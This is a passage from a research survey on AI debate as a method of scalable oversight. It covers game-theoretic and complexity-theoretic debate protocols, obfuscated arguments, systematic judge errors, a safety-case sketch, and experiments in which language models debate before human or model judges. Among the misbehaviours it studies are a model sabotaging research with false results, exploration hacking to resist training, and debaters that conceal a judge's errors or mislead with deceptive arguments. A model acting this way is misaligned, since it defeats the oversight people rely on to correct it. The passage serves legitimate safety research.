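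Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to the wrong decision under each rule, and they treat a coin toss as half a mistake.

| Format and rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins with any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One speaker, best possible rule | 4 |
| Two speakers at the same time, best possible rule | 5 |
| Two speakers in turn, best possible rule | 3 |
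| Two speakers in turn, reply must come from the same group | 7 |

The best rule for one speaker divides the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the speaker to present two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in one group, so nobody who deserves to win loses. A speaker with only two favourable facts wins wrongly in four of the ten possible cases.

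When the debaters take turns, the best rule specifies which replies defeat which arguments, even though every fact has equal weight. A debater who gives any other reply in effect admits to having none of the required ones. People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how to answer evidence that education had worsened in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but time to cite only one city. Half chose Manila. In a second group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, 78% chose Brussels.

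The intuitive version of the rule, however, performs worse than listening to one speaker under a good rule. If the judge requires only an answer from the same region, treating the Far East as one region and everywhere else as the other, the debate produces seven mistakes. Adding an opponent therefore improves decisions only if the judge also interprets the exchange well.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a format in which the judge always decides correctly. The first debater names three facts as favourable, and the second wins only by proving that one of them is not. A debater who has the majority can name three favourable facts, while one who lacks it must include at least one that is not. The judge never has to check more than one fact. Irving and colleagues hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and in this format it is, because the opponent knows every fact and can prove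 any of them.

### Which conditions real judges violate

The favourable results depend on some or all of four conditions: the judge can check messages, the speakers have opposed interests, they have equal access to the evidence, and the judge infers correctly from what they leave out. When the facts can be checked, a single speaker is enough if the judge is suitably suspicious, and a trusting judge can still reach the truth if the speakers are well matched and fully opposed.

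A developer can give two AI debaters opposed interests by rewarding each only when the other loses. If the debaters are copies of the same model, they also have roughly equal access to evidence, but if both lack a fact, neither can point it out. Someone asking an ordinary assistant for advice hears from no second speaker, so they have to rely on checking the assistant's claims and being suspicious of them.

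Judges can't check a claim when the question is beyond their expertise, which is also when advice is most useful. Drawing the right inference from what a speaker leaves out is even harder, because the judge has to know what the speaker knew and could have shown. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who were never told the right answers showed little sign of noticing that a model was always wrong, so they could hardly have inferred much from what it left out.

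Reward models violate the last condition by construction. In equilibrium, the judge interprets messages correctly given the speaker's current strategy. A reward model learns from earlier answers and, unless developers retrain it, keeps judging the same way while training changes the speaker. Suppose a judge learned to trust reports of guilt when every investigation was thorough, and never revises that trust. A prosecutor who then designed investigations to point to guilt for every defendant would win every case, and the judge would be right 30% of the time.

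## Computational models of debate and their failure cases

In Glazer and Rubinstein's most reliable format, the judge has to check only one disputed fact. Irving and colleagues extend this idea to questions whose full answer is too long for the judge to read.

### The debate game

Two players see a question, and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which player gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each player gains only what the other loses.

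Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as she felt sure might have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement or Alaska after Alice's reply. She should wait until one player has nothing left to say that could change her mind. Each player answers only the other's last point and loses by switching to a new argument, so they never list every consideration. If both always choose their best reply, the judge can settle the question by judging the last disputed statement.

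Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program to find a setting where lying is provably harder than refuting a lie. The program runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one speaker, it can also check solutions that it could not have found, such as a completed sudoku. With two speakers who play optimally and take polynomially many turns, a suitable judge can decide any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

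### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with the task of counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
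|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If her total is wrong, at least one of her halves must be wrong, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had said six and divided it truthfully, Bob could not have won. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate takes 30 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

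Bob can follow the error only if he knows which half contains it, and for that he needs the true counts. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits, or about 10^30 steps for 200-bit numbers. If Bob had to guess, his chance of following a single error through 30 rounds would be about one in a billion. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy for real debates.

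Even if optimal play favours honesty, training might not reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest and, because they no longer encounter lies, forget how to expose them. A player that starts lying again can then win. A player that expects to lose may also try a misleading argument because it might work, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight.

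### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the debate game with human debaters and judges and fixed several problems. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. Rewarding only wins also encouraged overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the accuracy of stated probabilities instead of counting wins.

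They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Known tests quickly prove that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and still can't tell when the dishonest debater divides the ranges further.

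A judge might learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard. But Barnes and Christiano could also construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or gathered enough false ones to support almost anything.

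An honest debater who can't find the flaw in a long argument can only reply that there must be one somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who accepts long arguments unless someone finds a flaw will therefore accept many false ones, but rejecting long arguments would also rule out many correct ones. Checking random steps helps only if the argument is short or can fail only if many steps are flawed. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 random steps has a 10% chance of finding it.

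Barnes and Christiano conclude that when honest debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only conclusions that those debaters could verify with that power. They think experts are justifiably confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because much expertise consists of concepts and intuitions learned from many examples.

### Writing out the whole argument

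*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest player needs only about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

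They also cover judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate what share of human raters would agree that the flaw is clear, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if their answer is close enough to it. The players also generate random numbers together, so that Alice cannot pick a series of individually plausible but lucky outcomes.

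The number of human judgements required grows with the square of the argument's sensitivity, *K*. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. A conclusion that fails if any one of 1,000 judgements goes wrong can have a *K* of nearly 1,000. Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

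The theorem helps only with arguments that a model can write out in full and that people could check by reading everything. A programmer, for instance, would have to explain every part of a large program in advance. The proof therefore doesn't cover the expert knowledge that worried Barnes and Christiano, which may be impossible to justify in a written argument of practical length.

### Estimating where the flaws are

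Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the narrowing but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats. She gains if Bob's new estimates show she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if they show the opposite. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

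Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can reject the whole argument without finding its flaw by saying that at least one of them must be false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. And for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to

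(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance for error. If Bob plays this well and Alice's average reward is still close to 1/ρ^(*d*+1), she must be answering nearly every question correctly. Developers could therefore estimate her accuracy from her reward without an answer key, though only if Bob has learned to play well and the human judgements in the final round are reliable.

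The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she can answer every subquestion in her argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, for some small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case, so a 2% chance of error in each study means at most an 8% chance for the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all of 20 subclaims to be true, ρ is 20 and the limit is 40%.

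The protocol keeps the false positive rate low by rejecting unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks quickly with depth, to 1/2,048 when ρ is 2 and the depth is 10. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is about 420 million if η is a tenth of that reward. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability.

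### How much a judge must read, and what debaters must learn

A judge with limited time needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge must inspect. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of a faulty one. The judge reads that location, the operation's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. However, the proof again gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscation.

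All these results also assume that the debaters already know what the judge will accept, but in training they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model this as a series of questions. On each one, a proposer picks an answer, debates a responder and sees the verdict but not the correct answer. The paper constructs cases in which debaters who try to beat each other can't learn the correct answers at all, but debaters who cooperate, and so can choose arguments that make the verdicts more informative, make only a fixed number of mistakes.

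Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, a few wrong labels do limited damage, and the learner's error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. They show that in debate, for any constant *d* above 1, some problems cause the best learner to make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge but at least some constant multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs in *k* rounds. On such problems, if the judge is wrong 1% of the time, the debaters could be wrong much more often. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

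### When the judge's errors are predictable

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but a predictable error can make the wrong answer win every time. Suppose Alice and Bob count the primes from 1 to 128, and the judge believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime but classifies the other 127 numbers correctly. The right count is 31, but if Alice gives it, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and win when Alice says it isn't prime. If Alice says 32 and includes 91 in her count, all her other claims are true and Bob has no winning reply. Optimal play therefore produces the wrong answer, even though the judge is right about more than 99% of the numbers. Training rewards the players for not revealing the judge's error, even though they know about it.

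Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training people to judge, and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule for when nobody knows which of the judge's answers are wrong. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace up to that fraction of the judge's answers with any answers he likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of changes. In the prime example, Bob could defeat the false count of 32 by replacing one answer. But the true count of 31 would also lose, because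 changing one answer changes an exact count. A weaker claim, such as that there are at least 25 primes, would survive. Like prover-estimator debate, the rule protects against false conclusions by giving up some true ones.

Bob's list of replacements could be too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up. The judge would also ask the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't replace too many answers. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

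The meaning of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions but about most of the strange ones that skilled debaters would steer them toward. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with better-resourced teams, but this would reveal only the errors that extra time and expertise correct.

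Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Voudouris argues that juries help if the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that the jurors share. If each of seven jurors has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong only 0.3% of the time. But if 60% of people believe that 91 is prime, a majority of seven randomly chosen jurors will believe it 71% of the time. Debaters rewarded for winning would steer toward questions that most people get wrong.

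Juries of AI judges may have the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, the errors of jurors based on the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so a majority vote could correct little. Mixing different models did not make the errors independent, although *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that diverse panels were more accurate even before the debate.

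### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examine what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The company must defend four claims:

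1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. The company would therefore need evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards, but Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.

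To support the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each. Debate must reach nearly the same answers as this procedure. That requires a solution to obfuscation and, in the protocols they expect to use, stable arguments. The procedure must also give true answers. It could fail if a word changes meaning between subclaims, because a judge who sees only one final step would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. The simulated judge must also match real people, and those people's systematic errors must be small. Trial debates on mathematics could measure those errors, but the results might not apply to questions without known answers.

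Buhl and colleagues restrict the model to technical research questions, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about them. One copy works in an isolated data centre that the company regularly resets, and another can advise staff but can't run code. These limits support the fourth claim by making it harder for a few errors to add up to a disaster. Where one error could be catastrophic, it would be too late to correct the model afterwards, so the company would need separate evidence that the model wasn't merely behaving well during training.

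## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Theorems about debate assume near-perfect play, so they can't show how often ordinary people or language models pick the right answer after reading a debate. An experiment can measure this only if the researchers know the answer and the judge does not. From 2022 to 2024, researchers usually arranged this by letting the speakers read a story and hiding some or all of it from the judge. These were the founding experiments on debate between language models. The strongest models in them, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

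### Questions about a hidden story

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset with passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and multiple-choice questions written by people who had read the whole passage. People working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while overall human accuracy was 93.5%. One of the dataset's developers put the reading time at 20 to 45 minutes in a talk about it, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

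Debate researchers mostly use questions about old science-fiction stories. They choose questions that nearly everyone can answer after reading the story but most people get wrong after skimming it, and they keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The speaker for the wrong answer can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and argue that bounty hunters would feel the same. The other speaker can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

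### Early null results

The first experiments only partly hid the story from the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could look through the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well.

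Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to an earlier experiment in which neither writer replied to the other. Sixteen carefully selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger incentives to abstain when unsure didn't change the conclusion.

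These judges could look for the answer themselves, so they depended less on the speakers than judges who could not see the evidence would. The writers also had a reason to work harder when arguing for the wrong answer, because they earned a larger bonus for each judge they misled than for each one they convinced of the truth.

### Human debaters and a fully hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) removed the judge's access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which a single speaker had twice the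 space and a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant it as a worst case of the dishonesty that RLHF might produce.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Consultants also quoted more in each round. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need less evidence to establish a point because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it.

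Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges earned points for the accuracy of their stated probabilities and lost a few points for each extra round. The average judge working with a human consultant would have scored higher by calling both answers equally likely and stopping immediately.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 as the speaker, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at misleading judges. In consultancy, they were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

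Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six in consultancy. This was the first hint that a speaker's skill has opposite effects in the two formats, but neither change was statistically significant. The mix of participants was also different when the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project.

### Debate with stronger AI speakers

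Khan and colleagues varied the skill of AI speakers directly. In their main comparison, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. Each debater could use 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so the judge got the same amount of text in both formats. The debaters wrote at the same time and saw each other's arguments only in the next round. The human judges were 21 paid workers, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen them for agreeing with other workers and giving clear explanations, without checking their answers against the correct ones.

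Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no speaker. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between that score and the model judges' 48%. The 60% figure for humans comes from a separate test with 24 questions, so their gain from debate over no speaker is approximate. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds didn't improve their accuracy.

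Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the published code on 40 questions without selecting arguments for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo was right 40% of the time alone and 82.5% of the time after a debate. It was right 97.5% of the time with an honest consultant and 32.5% with a dishonest one, an average of 65%. (Fleming gives the average as 57.5%, which does not match those figures.)

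| Study | Speakers | Judges | No speaker | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Fleming | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 40% | 65% | 82.5% |

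The one row in which debate did not beat consultancy may be due to how the researchers prompted GPT-4. In a pilot with the same version of the model and no selection for persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate.

Some of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing both sides. With debaters trained on this task, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports judge accuracy on hard questions of 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate.

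### Measuring and raising persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by the *win rate*, the share of questions on which the judge picked a debater's answer. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so neither gained from having the easier answer to defend.

To compare 20 debaters without running every possible match, they held a tournament and converted the win rates into *Elo ratings*, a system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

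1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a debater with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates. They used the correct answers only afterwards, to see how much better each debater did when it argued for the truth.

The 20 debaters were versions of four language models with different amounts of extra help. For best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo chose among up to 32 candidate arguments without seeing the story, rating each by how likely it was to convince it. For critique and refinement, another model read the story and wrote several criticisms of an argument. A rating model picked the most helpful criticism, and the debater revised its argument in response. Best-of-N raised persuasiveness more, although the gains levelled off after 16 candidates. The choice of language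 model affected persuasiveness more than either method.

### Opposite effects in debate and consultancy

After the tournament, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. More persuasive debaters also gained more from arguing for the correct answer. Both trends held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, even though GPT-4-Turbo still selected the arguments.

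In consultancy, by contrast, selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, and the judge became less accurate overall.

A smaller test suggests that the debate result also holds for human judges. They were less accurate when they read debates between weaker models, though those debates covered different questions. However, they were almost equally accurate with two of these weaker debaters whose Elo ratings differed by 139 points, so people and model judges probably find different things persuasive.

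Khan and colleagues attribute the decline in consultancy to the models' earlier RLHF training, which had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selection therefore had more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches. Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement in debate to the growing advantage of arguing for the truth, which fits Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

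Their analysis of judges' mistakes suggests how skill could produce both results. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. A more skilled debater should do this less often. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant should hide it better. Michael and colleagues had found the same pattern in about 25 mistakes per format.

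Judge accuracy in consultancy falls as consultants win more often, partly because half of them defend wrong answers. If consultants always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time. If they win 80% of the time, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time, even if every honest consultant wins. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is the other's loss.

Even a trick that works equally well for true and false answers can therefore reduce accuracy in consultancy. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and a more confident style triples the odds of acceptance for both. The judge would then accept about 94% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, and accuracy would fall from 75% to 66%. If both debaters in a debate use the style, its effects should roughly cancel out.

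This cancellation could explain why persuasive tricks did little harm in debate, but not why judges became more accurate. For judges to become more accurate, skill must have helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones. Better use of evidence is a plausible reason, since stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations.

### The role of verified quotations

The debaters marked their quotations, and a program compared each one with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled exact matches as verified and all others as unverified, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Anthropic (2023) used a similar check in earlier debate experiments.

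Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by letting speakers use only quotations, only their own words, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with the speakers' words alone, in both debate and consultancy. Letting speakers add their own words to the quotations made the judges less accurate, because it helped the speakers defending wrong answers. This matches the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped people but arguments did not. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

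The labels marking quotations as verified or unverified helped only if the judge used them. Under their first instructions, model judges gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, and changing the labels on finished debates did not change the judges' accuracy. With stricter instructions, the judges discounted unverified quotations.

The quotation check confirms only that the words appear in the story, so a genuine quotation can still mislead. The alien ship does say that its masters want the captives unharmed, and a consultant, who has no opponent, could quote that line and omit the rest. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and gains by pointing out what the first speaker left out. The design therefore meets most of the conditions under which economists expect rival speakers to reveal the truth.

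Khan and colleagues say that, without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story that made it correct. The judge, who cannot read the real story, could not tell which version was true. They expect useful debates in other fields to need an equivalent to verified evidence, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. Much of a language model's knowledge comes from its training and has no single source that the model could quote.

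### Honest models and mild selection

The debaters had already learned to avoid falsehoods, so they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when their instructions forbade it. Concessions raise the judge's accuracy by revealing the answer, but they don't show that debate can expose a determined liar. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and favouring prompts that won more debates, but they say it remains unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

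*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also found that models argue most persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Some of the advantage of truth may therefore come from the debaters' habits rather than the evidence, and if so, training them to win could reduce that advantage. Honesty training can't fully explain the advantage, though, because human judges also did well with the student debaters, who had practised arguing for assigned positions.

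The researchers also corrected for two of the judge's biases before they measured anything. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so they limited argument length. It also favoured answers in certain positions, so they had it judge each debate twice, with the answers in both orders. These precautions made the comparison fairer, but they also blocked two ways in which selection for persuasiveness could have exploited the judge.

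The selection was mild, because it happened only when the models wrote their arguments and it didn't change the models themselves. Training could make exceptionally persuasive falsehoods common, but choosing among 16 candidates would rarely produce one. The rise in accuracy under best-of-N therefore doesn't show that accuracy would keep rising under stronger optimization.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debaters' instructions for persuasiveness over 20 generations. They wrote the instructions in seven styles, including rational argument, flattery and deception. After each generation's tournament, they dropped the less successful half in most styles and had a model write variations on the rest. With a small Qwen 2.5 model and ten questions, instructions with higher Elo ratings tended to produce more accurate judges (a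 correlation of 0.89). But the comparison included one style that the researchers had deliberately kept inept, which probably strengthened the correlation.

The researchers also selected pairs of instructions by how often each pair helped the judge find the right answer. On the questions used for selection, these pairs often did better than instructions selected for persuasiveness, but on new questions the instructions selected for persuasiveness frequently matched or beat them. Most of these comparisons used ten questions or fewer.

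In an example run with 100 questions, rational argument led the ratings for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The original deception instructions told the debater to lie and invent data. A higher rating for deception doesn't by itself mean that judges became less accurate, but Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimize for persuasion alone.

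### Access to the text is not the same as greater ability

In Khan and colleagues' main comparison with model judges, the speakers and the judge were copies of the same model, and the speakers' only advantage was that they had read the story. Quoting a single sentence from the story could often give the judge the missing information. A more intelligent speaker might instead rely on a long chain of reasoning that the judge couldn't follow even with quotations. The stories were also short enough for both debaters to know all the evidence, which is unlikely in a dispute about a large scientific literature.

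When Khan and colleagues tried debate without a text hidden from the judge, it mostly failed. GPT-4 judges that read debates between copies of GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten sets of questions. Reading arguments by GPT-4, a stronger model, did not help Claude 2 answer general-knowledge questions either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar divide. Debate beat unaided judgement when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

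## Debate experiments in which the judge sees the question or holds prior beliefs

If only the debaters have read a story, they can help the judge by quoting the right sentence. When the judge can see the same text, they have to help in some other way, such as by pointing out an error the judge missed. Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether debate helps such judges. Five of their nine sets of two-option questions covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and on these the judge had the same text as the debaters and could differ from them only in ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

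Judges did better on these questions with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared much less favorably with a judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and the weakest and strongest judges both did worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training gives models practice at answering questions directly but little at judging debates.

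The experiments also included cases where the speaker argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 84% of these questions. A judge who heard only that speaker tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

Picking the most persuasive of four candidate arguments raised the debaters' Elo ratings without significantly raising judge accuracy. Debaters found it easier to argue for the truth, but on questions without a hidden text this advantage didn't clearly grow with their skill. The rising trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on hiding the stories from the judge.

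### When a critic helps

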